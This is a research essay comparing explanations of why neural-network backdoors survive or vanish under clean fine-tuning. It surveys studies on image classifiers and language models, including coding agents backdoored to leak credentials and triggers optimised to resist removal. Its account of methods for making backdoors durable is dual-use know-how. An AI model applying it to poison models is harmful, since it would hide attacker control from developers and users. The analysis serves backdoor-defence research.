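Unlike a typical trigger, the box was in at least 60% of the training images in the second experiment, and it always matched the true class. A trigger is usually much rarer and overrides the true class, as in an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), where a small red square marks only 1% of the training images.

A network that ignores the box still has low loss on images with boxes, because the box and the photograph indicate the same label, but a network that ignores a trigger has high backdoor loss, because the planted label is wrong. So the absence of a barrier on images with boxes isn't evidence about backdoor loss along the line to a repaired model. The nearest equivalent to measuring backdoor loss is the test with swapped photographs, where following the box and recognising the object give different answers.

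The box and the trigger also affect the rest of the network differently. The box competes with object recognition, because a network that can predict the label from the box is under less pressure to learn from the photograph. A trigger leaves most images unchanged, so the network has to learn the ordinary task anyway. The CIFAR-10 backdoors that Zhao and colleagues tested did not survive fine-tuning on a few dozen clean images, while the box still controlled most predictions after fine-tuning on 2,500. This is surprising, because a network with a trigger has less left to learn from clean images, so the trigger might be expected to survive at least as well as the box. The networks and training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests caution about applying results from cues to triggers.

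Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested a case in between. They put a yellow square on some of the dog images in ImageNet, left the labels alone, and fine-tuned the resulting ResNet-18 on other tasks whose images had no squares. Adding the square to test images still caused extra mistakes. The effect was weaker when fine-tuning changed every layer than when it changed only the last one. Putting squares on more of the dog images made the original network more sensitive to them, but had no clear effect on how much sensitivity remained after fine-tuning.

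Cues and triggers are not sharply distinct. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some cats in ImageNet without changing any labels, and adding a hat to other images then made the network more likely to answer "cat". They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet models that nobody has tampered with. They argue that, without further assumptions, nothing distinguishes a backdoor trigger from any other feature in the data.

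The fine-tuning data make a clearer difference. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, after full fine-tuning, a chest X-ray model still relied on text in the image corners in 121 of 123 affected images. The fine-tuning images had the same kind of text, which still helped to predict disease, so training continued to reward this reliance, and that explains the result without appealing to a basin.

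Fine-tuning can remove a cue when the new data contradict it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected biases inherited from pre-training, often with almost no loss in performance. Salman and colleagues removed the yellow square's influence by spreading squares evenly across the classes of the new task, provided they trained every layer. A developer who knows about a cue can collect such counterexamples. Someone cleaning a backdoored model usually doesn't know the trigger, so the clean data neither reinforce the backdoor nor contradict it.

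## The case that the width of the backdoor's own basin decides

The shared-basin explanation is based on clean loss, and a second explanation is based on backdoor loss. A backdoored model also lies in a basin of backdoor loss, and its backdoor works as long as its weights stay there. Whatever happens to the clean loss, a small change in the weights takes the model out of this basin if it is narrow but not if it is wide.

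A standard approximation makes the idea more exact. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights w by a small amount Δ. Then

L_b(w + Δ) ≈ L_b(w) + g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where L_b is the backdoor loss, g is its gradient at w, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in each direction. A fully trained backdoor has a backdoor loss close to its minimum, so g is nearly zero and the curvature term decides the outcome. (The explanation based on gradients concentrates on g·Δ.) The curvature term is at most ½λD², where D is the distance moved and λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, meaning the curvature in the most sharply curved direction.

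For example, a backdoor loss of 0.05 corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the planted output. If λ is 500, moving the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction adds 2.5 to the loss, and the probability drops to about 8%. If λ is 5, the same move adds 0.025, and the probability is still about 93%.

Unlike the first account, this one predicts that ordinary backdoors will often disappear, even when fine-tuning never leaves the clean-loss basin, because ordinary poisoning does nothing to widen the basin of backdoor loss.

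### Losing the backdoor without leaving the clean-loss basin

Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) observed this in image classifiers in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which contains photographs of traffic signs, and planted a backdoor with a common trigger called BadNets, here a small coloured square in the bottom right corner. They then fine-tuned each network on clean images and tested networks at points along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. Clean loss and accuracy stayed level along the line, while backdoor loss climbed gradually and attack success fell to nearly zero by the end.

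This result matches the earlier example of models A and B, where there was no barrier in clean loss between them and the backdoor worked only at A. Here fine-tuning reached a model like B, so even the weaker form of the geometric argument's second premise, that the models fine-tuning actually reaches keep the backdoor, fails for these networks. There was no barrier in backdoor loss either, since it rose gradually as fine-tuning left the backdoor's basin.

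Pham and colleagues then trained backdoors that were meant to survive fine-tuning. They favoured regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and put the model through a mild round of training on clean data before release. Attack success stayed high and backdoor loss stayed low along the line in weight space from one of these models to its fine-tuned copy.

The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, after 50 epochs of fine-tuning on 5% of the training data, at each of two learning rates. Before fine-tuning, every model had an attack success rate of at least 97%. The Blended trigger is a whole picture mixed into the input image, and ImageNet-10 is a set of ten ImageNet classes. The durable columns come from one of several versions of the method.

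| Data and trigger | Ordinary, rate 0.005 | Ordinary, rate 0.01 | Durable, rate 0.005 | Durable, rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 14.1 | 1.8 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 58.3 | 8.5 | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 93.3 | 3.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 52.7 | 1.9 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet-10, BadNets | 6.7 | 10.5 | 99.8 | 76.5 |
| ImageNet-10, Blended | 2.9 | 6.9 | 81.7 | 74.1 |

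The third row best fits the idea of a basin of limited width. Doubling the learning rate turned a backdoor that nearly always worked into one that almost never did, while clean accuracy stayed at 97%. Ordinary backdoors also differed widely. On CIFAR-10 at the lower learning rate, the success rate of one based on a faint wave pattern fell below 1%, while Blended's remained at 58%.

The ImageNet-10 rows are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning cut the clean accuracy of the ordinary BadNets model from 90% to 73% at the lower rate and 51% at the higher one, so that model had also left the region of low clean loss. The durable model kept 87% and 85% at the same rates. The durable training stabilised the network's ordinary behaviour along with its backdoor.

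Other measurements of ordinary backdoors disagree with these. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, also tested a Blended backdoor on CIFAR-10, using a close relative of ResNet-18, 5% clean data and a learning rate of 0.01. Fine-tuning reduced attack success only from 98% to 82%, whereas Pham and colleagues reduced it to 8.5% in half as many epochs. For the BadNets square, attack success after fine-tuning was almost the same in the two studies, at 1.7% and 1.8%.

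Zhu and colleagues also found that their fine-tuning barely changed the overall size of each neuron's weights in the last convolutional layer. They suggest that the model already fitted the clean images well, so fine-tuning had little to correct. The width of the basin therefore matters only relative to how far fine-tuning moves the model, and two fairly similar set-ups can evidently move a model by very different amounts.

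A backdoor planted directly in the weights survived just as unevenly. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), 20 epochs of fine-tuning on 1% of the training set reduced attack success from 60.8% to 21.9% for a ResNet-18 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at 99% or more for both a small convolutional network and an image transformer.

### How much of the durability comes from flatness

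The durable models in the table had flat training and a round of clean training before release, and the ordinary ones had neither. Pham and colleagues also tested each one without the other, using the BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10. The last column shows attack success after FT-SAM, a repair method by Zhu and colleagues.

| How the backdoor was trained | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Plain fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | FT-SAM |
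|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Flat training only | 28.6 | 3.1 | 99.99 |
| Early clean training only | 96.3 | 40.5 | 6.1 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Flat training alone made almost no difference to whether the backdoor survived plain fine-tuning. Early clean training helped it survive much more. This weakens the view that width decides, because flat training was supposed to supply the width. In another test, Pham and colleagues used larger steps in the early clean training, and that training alone cut attack success from 100% to 7%, even though the model had already had flat training.

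Flat training did help models that also had early clean training, raising their survival at the higher rate from 40.5% to 100%. But early clean training may work for a different reason. Pham and colleagues found that, in the first stage of fine-tuning, gradients were much larger for ordinary backdoored models than for durable ones, which they take to mean that fine-tuning can push ordinary models out of the backdoor's basin more easily. Smaller gradients also produce smaller steps, however. The durable models had already trained on clean images outside the poisoned set, so fine-tuning probably moved them less. This would make D smaller in the formula above, and the backdoor would survive even if λ had not changed.

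Moving both kinds of model the same distance and comparing their backdoor loss would separate the two effects. The interpolation plots don't do this, because each line ends wherever fine-tuning stopped.

The theory in *BadCLIP++* (2026) supports the same view. The paper plants backdoors in models that match images with captions and derives an upper bound on how much one step of clean fine-tuning can raise backdoor loss. A flatter landscape around the model widens the range of safe step sizes. But the conclusion that clean fine-tuning leaves attack success intact also requires a small learning rate and gradients on clean and triggered data that point in similar directions.

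### Narrow basins in language models

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to language models in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*. They noted that many language-model backdoors disappear when users fine-tune the model on their own tasks, and they treated this fine-tuning as a drift of the weights away from the backdoored model. They changed the weights by controlled amounts along two perpendicular directions and measured backdoor loss at each point. After conventional poisoning, the region of low backdoor loss was narrow and sharp, so even a modest drift took the model out of it and the backdoor stopped working.

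The team used three small models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The triggers were the sentence "no cross, no crown", the word "DEPLOYMENT" (much like the tag in *Sleeper Agents*), and discussion of Joe Biden. The planted outputs were an insult and a refusal to help. The later fine-tuning contained no triggers and covered school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or following general instructions.

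The team then widened the basin deliberately. They argue that a backdoor depends on a small, very sensitive part of weight space, so instead of protecting every weight equally, as standard flat training does, they focused on the directions to which the backdoor was most sensitive. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* reports that these backdoors kept a high attack success rate across all three models and all three tasks, with competitive performance on ordinary inputs.

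The probe supports the width explanation more directly than the image experiments do, because it measures backdoor loss around the model and doesn't depend on where a fine-tuning run ended. But it covers only two directions in a space with a billion dimensions, and width can vary enormously between directions, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared random changes to a model's weights with the worst-case one. The width that matters for a backdoor is the width in the directions fine-tuning takes, and those change with the task.

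The models in the 2026 experiments were also small. A narrow basin would not explain the persistent backdoor in the 8B model from the *Sleeper Agents* replications, unless fine-tuning hardly moved that model's weights in the directions that would remove the backdoor.

The fine-tuning method partly determines how far and in which directions a model can move. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, on backdoors planted in the weights of language models. In one set of results, the attack success rate on film reviews was 78% after full fine-tuning and 99.7% after LoRA. The rates were 43% and 93% on customer reviews, and 99.6% and 100% on judging whether sentences are grammatical.

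The gap between the methods fits the idea that a backdoor survives when fine-tuning has little freedom to move the weights. But an ordinary backdoor kept 99.6% after full fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with a basin so narrow that any modest drift escapes it. More freedom also doesn't always reduce survival, since one variant of LoRA left only 43% on film reviews, well below full fine-tuning.

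The depth of the basin may matter as well as its width. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that, in language models that act as agents, attack success fell most during supervised fine-tuning, and some backdoors still worked after later reinforcement learning. Its analysis includes two factors in survival, gradients and the backdoor loss at the start of fine-tuning. This initial loss is the first term in the formula above. With the same curvature and movement, a backdoor that starts with a lower loss stays further from failing.

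### The two senses of flatness

Several repair methods remove backdoors by looking for flatness. This need not contradict the claim that flatness preserves backdoors, because the two groups of studies flatten different losses.

Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, is the usual way to find a flat region. It looks for weights w that minimise

max over ε of L(w + ε), with ε no larger than a chosen size ρ.

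SAM lowers the worst loss that a small change to the weights could cause. Its effect on a backdoor therefore depends on the data used to compute that loss. Pham and colleagues applied SAM to a mixture of clean and triggered images when they planted their backdoors, so training favoured weights whose neighbours also had low backdoor loss. FT-SAM, the 2023 repair method, applies it to clean images only. Nothing in that objective keeps backdoor loss low, so the search for flat clean loss can move the model to weights where the backdoor fails.

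FT-SAM works well on ordinary backdoors. Zhu and colleagues tested it against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5% clean data. Average attack success was 96% before repair, 39% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy rose from 91% to 92%. On the Blended backdoor, which is hard to remove, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 5%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to FT-SAM's effect on backdoor-related neurons rather than to flatness. They measured how much each neuron's activity changed when the trigger appeared, and the neurons that responded most tended to have the largest weights. FT-SAM allows larger perturbations to larger weights, so it changed these neurons the most and shrank them. Its gradients were also much larger than those of plain fine-tuning. Someone who favours the width explanation could argue that FT-SAM works because it moves the weights further, but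 the shrinking of particular neurons is a more specific explanation and is supported by direct measurements.

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, make the stronger claim that moving to a flatter region removes the backdoor. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, computed on clean training data. They compared several ways of fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using a clean set about 1% the size of the training data.

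| Repair | Largest eigenvalue, clean loss | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Fine-tune the whole network | 4.4 | 4.9 | 85.9 |
| Fine-tune the last layer, ordinary optimizer | 556.1 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Fine-tune the last layer, curvature-aware optimizer | 2.8 | 1.9 | 88.3 |

Sharpness and attack success either both fell or neither did, and the pattern was the same for three other attacks. The correlation is striking, but successful fine-tuning changes many things at once, so the table can't show that flatness caused the repair.

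In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, the same group (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) built a second method on this idea. It penalises sharpness while discouraging changes to the weights that matter most for clean data. They argue that a backdoored model ends in a sharper minimum than a clean model because it has to learn both clean and poisoned data. They support this with measurements during training and with a theorem that gives the backdoored model a higher upper limit on its curvature. The two models could have equal curvature even if their limits differ, so the support comes mainly from the measurements. It is also somewhat unclear which loss these describe. They call the minimum sharper with respect to clean data, but compute the Hessian on "the training samples", which for a backdoored model include triggered ones.

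Separating the two losses removes the contradiction in principle. A model can be flat in clean loss and have no backdoor, or be flat in both losses and have a durable one. Pham and colleagues' experiments suggest that models of the second kind exist. Most of the images they used for flat training were clean, so the training should have flattened clean loss too, and the backdoor still worked on every triggered test image. If so, a sharp clean loss is a common side effect of ordinary poisoning, but a backdoor doesn't require it.

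Their test of FT-SAM on the flat-trained model also fits this. FT-SAM left attack success at 99.99%, perhaps because the model was already in a flat region of clean loss, where the method would move it little. Pham and colleagues suggest another reason, that ordinary training creates the large backdoor neurons that FT-SAM shrinks. Yet plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate cut the same model's attack success to 28.6%. If survival depended only on the basin's width, the backdoor should have survived both methods or neither, unless plain fine-tuning moved the model further. This result covers one trigger on one dataset, but it is evidence against treating the width of a backdoor's basin as a single quantity.

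On ImageNet-10, FT-SAM did weaken the durable Blended backdoors. It cut the attack success rate of the version in the table above from 97% to 47%, while clean accuracy fell from 88% to 83%. Another version's attack success rate fell to 36%.

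## The case that gradients decide and no basin wall is needed

Basin width matters only if fine-tuning moves the model towards the edge of the basin. The third explanation is that clean data may produce little or no gradient against a backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the backdoor can then survive even if no barrier surrounds it and its basin is narrow. *ATAAT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that control robots, argues that clean training mostly updates the neurons that are active on the new task, so a backdoor stored in otherwise dormant weights hardly changes.

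### One step of clean training

Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, both at the current weights w. One step of plain gradient descent with step size η changes the weights by Δ = −ηg_c. Putting this into the earlier approximation for backdoor loss and dropping the curvature term gives

L_b(w − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(w) − η g_b·g_c.

One gradient step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about −η times the inner product of the fine-tuning and backdoor gradients. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) used this estimate to study backdoors in language models.

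If the inner product of the clean and backdoor gradients is positive, a clean step lowers backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the step raises backdoor loss. If it is zero, the step leaves backdoor loss unchanged, to first order.

For example, suppose the gradients have lengths 2 and 0.5, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, and η is 0.01. Each step adds 0.003 to the backdoor loss. If nothing else changed, 100 steps would raise that loss from 0.05 to 0.35 and lower the probability of the planted output from 95% to 70%.

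Several papers report that the clean and backdoor gradients tend to be nearly at right angles. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that treats this as a key characteristic of backdoors. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who are not the team behind FT-SAM, conclude in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that clean training and the backdoor barely interfere with each other, so removing a backdoor takes data whose gradients align with it. Their theory treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights. Under that assumption the relevant gradients never change, so if they start at right angles, the backdoor is protected throughout training. They note that for some attacks the angle is well below 90 degrees.

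The inner product is also zero if the model starts at a minimum of backdoor loss, as *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) assumes. The explanation based on width covers that case. So a zero product supports the gradient explanation only if the product is zero because clean data don't act on the backdoor.

### A toy model

The following toy model is an illustration, not an experiment. A classifier gives its target class the score

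w·x + v·t,

where x holds the ordinary features of the input and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The logistic function turns this score into the probability of the target class. Let v = 5, and take a typical input from another class, with w·x = −2. Without the trigger, the target class gets a probability of 12%. With the trigger, the score is 3 and the probability is 95%, so the backdoor works.

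On each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to v is (p − y)t, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the correct answer is the target class and 0 otherwise. Clean data have t = 0, so this gradient is exactly zero.

Lowering v to 0 would remove the backdoor without crossing a clean-loss barrier, just as switching off the silent neuron did in the earlier example. Backdoor loss on the typical input would rise from 0.05 to 2.1. But fine-tuning never lowers v, because nothing pushes it in either direction.

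Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, changes v. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.000005. Halving v therefore takes about 138,600 steps, or 6,930 epochs with 2,500 clean examples in batches of 125. After 100 epochs, v has fallen by only about 1%, to 4.95.

These numbers depend heavily on the optimizer. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the decay about ten times faster at its usual setting of 0.9, so v would halve in about 693 epochs, or 69 at a learning rate of 0.1. Some versions of Adam add weight decay to the gradient and then rescale the sum, so a weight with no other gradient shrinks by about the full learning rate at every step. At a learning rate of 0.001, v would reach zero in about 5,000 steps.

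The backdoor can also fail while v stays at 5, because the triggered input's score also depends on w, which clean training changes. If fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident and moves w·x from −2 to −6, the triggered input's score is −1 and the target class has a probability of only 27%.

### Real triggers and shared weights

In a language model, the closest counterpart to the toy model's v is the vector stored for each word. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings of letters as triggers because their vectors would get almost no gradient during fine-tuning. Their most durable backdoor made a BERT model label every negative film review containing a trigger as positive, even after fine-tuning on clean reviews. Adding a very small weight decay made no difference. Raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 reduced the share of flipped reviews to 65% and accuracy on clean reviews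 from 92% to 90%. Since the fine-tuning data contained few or no triggers, the drop in flipped reviews probably came from changes to shared weights, like w in the toy model.

Kurita and colleagues also trained some backdoors with a penalty for gradients that oppose each other. When they used film reviews from a different source to plant the backdoor, one trained without the penalty flipped 14.5% of negative reviews after fine-tuning, and one trained with it flipped 99.8%. With two other sources, both kinds flipped 100%. On spam detection, a backdoor trained with the penalty worked on only 0.4% of messages, no better than a clean model. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the spam messages contained very strong signs of being spam. In the toy model, this corresponds to a w·x so negative that v can't outweigh it.

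Some backdoors rely on weights that the model also uses for normal tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes work by Lasnier and colleagues on triggers that make a model switch languages. The attention heads (parts of the network that move information between words) activated by these triggers overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language. The model also uses those heads on ordinary text, so clean training can produce gradients on them. Whether the backdoor survives would depend on the direction of those gradients.

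### Triggers with aligned gradients

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether the angle between the backdoor and clean gradients affects how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They compared an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens with one chosen to make the two gradients point in similar directions (P-Trojan). The backdoor trained the model to refuse to answer, and the clean task was judging the sentiment of short texts.

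On Qwen2.5-0.5B, both backdoors began with 100% attack success. The ordinary trigger had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.20, and the aligned trigger had one of 0.60. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, attack success fell to 70% for the ordinary trigger and stayed at 100% for the aligned trigger.

This fits the idea that better alignment helps a backdoor survive, but not the simple rule about signs. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so clean steps should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too. One possible reason is that the team measured gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer and not with respect to its weights. Their own theory suggests another. It bounds the backdoor loss after fine-tuning has moved the weights by a distance D:

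new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + ½βD² − kD cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients, β limits the curvature and k is a positive constant. The alignment term grows with D and the curvature term with D², so over a long enough distance the bound allows backdoor loss to rise even when the gradients agree. That distance is 2k cos θ/β, which is three times as far at a similarity of 0.60 as at 0.20. The curvature term is also where basin width comes in.

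The other comparisons are stronger evidence because they include a trigger optimised to produce the planted output without aligning the gradients. Optimisation alone did not reliably preserve the backdoor. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the aligned and unaligned triggers both began with a 100% success rate. After clean fine-tuning, the unaligned trigger worked 4% of the time and the aligned one 100%. On LLaMA3.2-1B, the figures were 77% and 100%. After further training on mathematics and programming, the unaligned trigger worked 15% to 29% of the time across the three models, and the aligned trigger 99% or 100%.

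A backdoor can also survive without gradient alignment. In the two larger models, a third kind of backdoor, written directly into the weights, worked only about half the time to begin with, but fine-tuning barely reduced that rate.

The training on mathematics and programming usually included some clean sentiment examples to keep the original skill. When Cui and colleagues left these out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the aligned trigger's success rate fell to 67%, whereas it stayed at 100% with the examples included. The gradient explanation predicts this, since only the sentiment examples had gradients aligned with the backdoor. But sentiment accuracy also fell further without the examples, to 81% rather than 88%. The examples may therefore have kept the model closer to where it started, which would fit either explanation based on basins.

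### Backdoors in coding agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues measured gradients in larger models. They planted backdoors in three Qwen models that fix software problems, so that a comment in the code made the agent issue a command that would leak credentials. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates on successful clean solutions and 150 steps of reinforcement learning on further software tasks.

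The ordinary backdoors all began with a 100% attack success rate. Clean fine-tuning reduced this to 8% in the 3-billion-weight model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8% respectively.

Surviving reinforcement learning is weaker evidence of a backdoor's durability than it looks. Reinforcement learning used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the earlier fine-tuning and a twentieth as many steps, so with an optimizer like Adam, the weights could move only about 1/2,000 as far. In a test that put the trigger near the start of the task, attack success in the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the difference was only six test cases.

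The team measured two properties of each model before clean fine-tuning. Strength is −log(L_b), apart from a tiny constant, so it is higher when backdoor loss is lower. Compatibility is

C = g_b·g_c / |g_b|,

the component of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor gradient. The first-order estimate predicts that one clean step changes backdoor loss by −η|g_b|C. The table also includes backdoors that the team had trained further to increase both properties.

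| Model and backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | Attack success after clean fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B, ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B, ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7 | 8 |
| 3B, strengthened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B, strengthened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B, strengthened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37 | 36 |

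In the ordinary models, clean gradients opposed the backdoor, and the backdoor weakened most where they opposed it most. Within each model size, raising both properties helped the backdoor survive. But the strengthened 30-billion-parameter model scored highest on both and kept only half the attack success of the strengthened 7-billion-parameter model, so the two properties don't predict survival well across models.

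To separate the effects of backdoor strength and compatibility, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, attack success after clean fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Within each of two narrow ranges of strength, attack success generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step.

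The toy model suggests why initial strength matters so much. When the planted output is almost certain, the backdoor gradient is roughly proportional to backdoor loss. If compatibility stays at the same negative value, each clean step multiplies backdoor loss by the same factor. Strength therefore falls at a steady rate, and a backdoor that starts twice as strong lasts about twice as long.

Changing one property in the sweeps also changed the other slightly, and the sweeps used an earlier division of the data in which some of the attacker's clean examples also appeared in the developer's fine-tuning set. Ordinary backdoors survived better under that division, at 40% instead of 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The sweeps are still good evidence that both properties matter, but the exact percentages may not hold for a developer whose data is entirely separate from the attacker's.

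### From one step to a whole run

A measurement at the start of fine-tuning is a poor guide to the thousandth step, because both gradients change as the weights move. In the sweep of backdoor strength, compatibility was near zero, so the first-order estimate predicted almost no change in backdoor loss, yet the weakest backdoors ended at 23%. Either gradients that opposed the backdoor must have appeared later, or the curvature terms must have mattered. Zhan and colleagues describe their estimate as local and say that it doesn't predict the full course of training or the effect of reinforcement learning.

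Measuring the gradients throughout training would solve part of this problem. For gradient descent with very small steps, the changes add up exactly:

final L_b − initial L_b = −∫ g_b·g_c ds,

where s is the learning rate times the number of steps so far. But this equation holds whatever the shape of the basins. If a backdoor survives, the integral must have stayed small or positive, and we would still need to know why. The gradient explanation has content of its own only when it gives a reason, such as clean data never activating the relevant weights.

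Training longer on the same data may also stop producing useful gradients. Zhan and colleagues gave the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model another 3,100 updates on the same clean examples, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. From a point near the end of that run, 800 more updates on the same examples left attack success at 16%, while 3,100 updates on new examples reduced it to 2%. A model that already fits its clean data gets only small gradients from it, so the backdoor can stop weakening long before it is gone. However, the new examples were unsuccessful attempts at the tasks, and the model trained on them for more updates, so the comparison doesn't show that novelty alone caused the larger drop.

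### Where the explanations disagree

A small change to the toy model separates the gradient explanation from the width explanation. Suppose the trigger sets t to 100 instead of 1, and v is 0.05. The model's outputs are the same as before, but the curvature of backdoor loss along v is 10,000 times greater. The basin is now so narrow in that direction that lowering v by 0.05 removes the backdoor, but the backdoor survives fine-tuning because clean data still give v no gradient. Conversely, a backdoor in a wide basin will eventually fail if clean gradients keep pushing against it. Adding random noise to the weights would therefore be a poor test of whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning.

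The two explanations also predict different changes in backdoor loss at the start of training. The loss should at first rise in proportion to the distance moved if opposing gradients weaken the backdoor, but with the square of the distance if the model starts at a minimum and curvature determines the rise, as Wei and colleagues point out. Learning rates offer another test. To first order, doubling the learning rate and halving the number of steps should leave the backdoor equally strong. Pham and Kurita each raised the learning rate without shortening training to match, so those experiments can't separate the effect of larger steps from that of more total movement.

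The shared clean-loss basin explanation predicts instead that something in the clean loss keeps fine-tuning from reaching models without the backdoor. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with four different backdoors on all the clean data available, then tested models along the line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones and up to the same distance beyond. For three of the four, backdoor loss was still low where fine-tuning stopped but rose substantially beyond that point, while clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning may have stopped because the clean gradient had vanished, or because the backdoor's basin extended past that point. Either way, no wall of high clean loss separated these fine-tuned models from weights where the backdoor was much weaker.

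## Whether a barrier separates the backdoored model from the repaired one

Only one of the three explanations, the shared clean-loss basin, predicts that a successful repair has to cross a barrier in clean loss. Under the other two, clean loss can stay level all the way from the backdoored model to the repaired one while backdoor loss rises. A further question is whether a repaired model has lost the backdoor for good or would regain it with a little more training.

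### Backdoor error along the line

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurements in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted several backdoors in image classifiers, repaired them with published methods, and tested mixtures along the straight line from the backdoored model W₀ (t = 0) to the repaired one (t = 1). At each point they measured backdoor error, which is 1 minus the attack success rate. It is close to 0 when the backdoor works and close to 1 after a successful repair.

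Min and colleagues found what they call a significant error barrier on every line from a backdoored model to a repaired one. They also drew lines between models repaired in different ways, and backdoor error stayed high along all of them. They concluded that backdoored and repaired models lie in separate loss basins, and that the repaired models share one.

On clean images, by contrast, the lines from backdoored to repaired models had almost no barrier in error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Judging by error, these repairs stopped the triggered behaviour without leaving the clean-loss basin, which agrees with Pham and colleagues' plots for plain fine-tuning. The backdoored and repaired models are therefore in "separate basins" only for triggered inputs.

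### Is it a barrier?

A barrier normally means a region of higher loss between two models that both perform well. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) counts two models as linearly connected only if their losses are comparable. The backdoored and repaired models can't meet this condition for backdoor error, because a successful repair makes that error high in the repaired model. Backdoor error has to rise from near 0 to near 1 along any path between them, so the rise by itself isn't evidence of a barrier.

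The barrier formula used so far subtracts the straight line between the two end values, which removes this built-in rise. What remains depends on where along the line the backdoor stops working. For the most thorough repair that Min and colleagues tested, backdoor error was still high at t = 0.2, where the backdoored model contributes 80% of the weights' value. If the error there is about 98%, it exceeds the interpolated value of 20% by 78 percentage points. The formula therefore gives a large barrier in backdoor error, even though no model along the line has appreciably higher backdoor error than the repaired model.

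Even the 0.78 may come from measuring error instead of loss. In the toy classifier from the discussion of gradients, the score of a typical triggered input was −2 + v, and the backdoor worked at v = 5. Suppose a repair lowers v to −10. The backdoor stops working when v falls below 2, which is 20% of the way along the line between the two models. Backdoor error jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, where its interpolated value is 0.2, so the barrier in error is 0.8. Backdoor loss at the same point is 0.69, below its interpolated value of 2.44. Since this loss is a convex function of v, it never rises above the straight line between its endpoint values, and the barrier in loss is zero.

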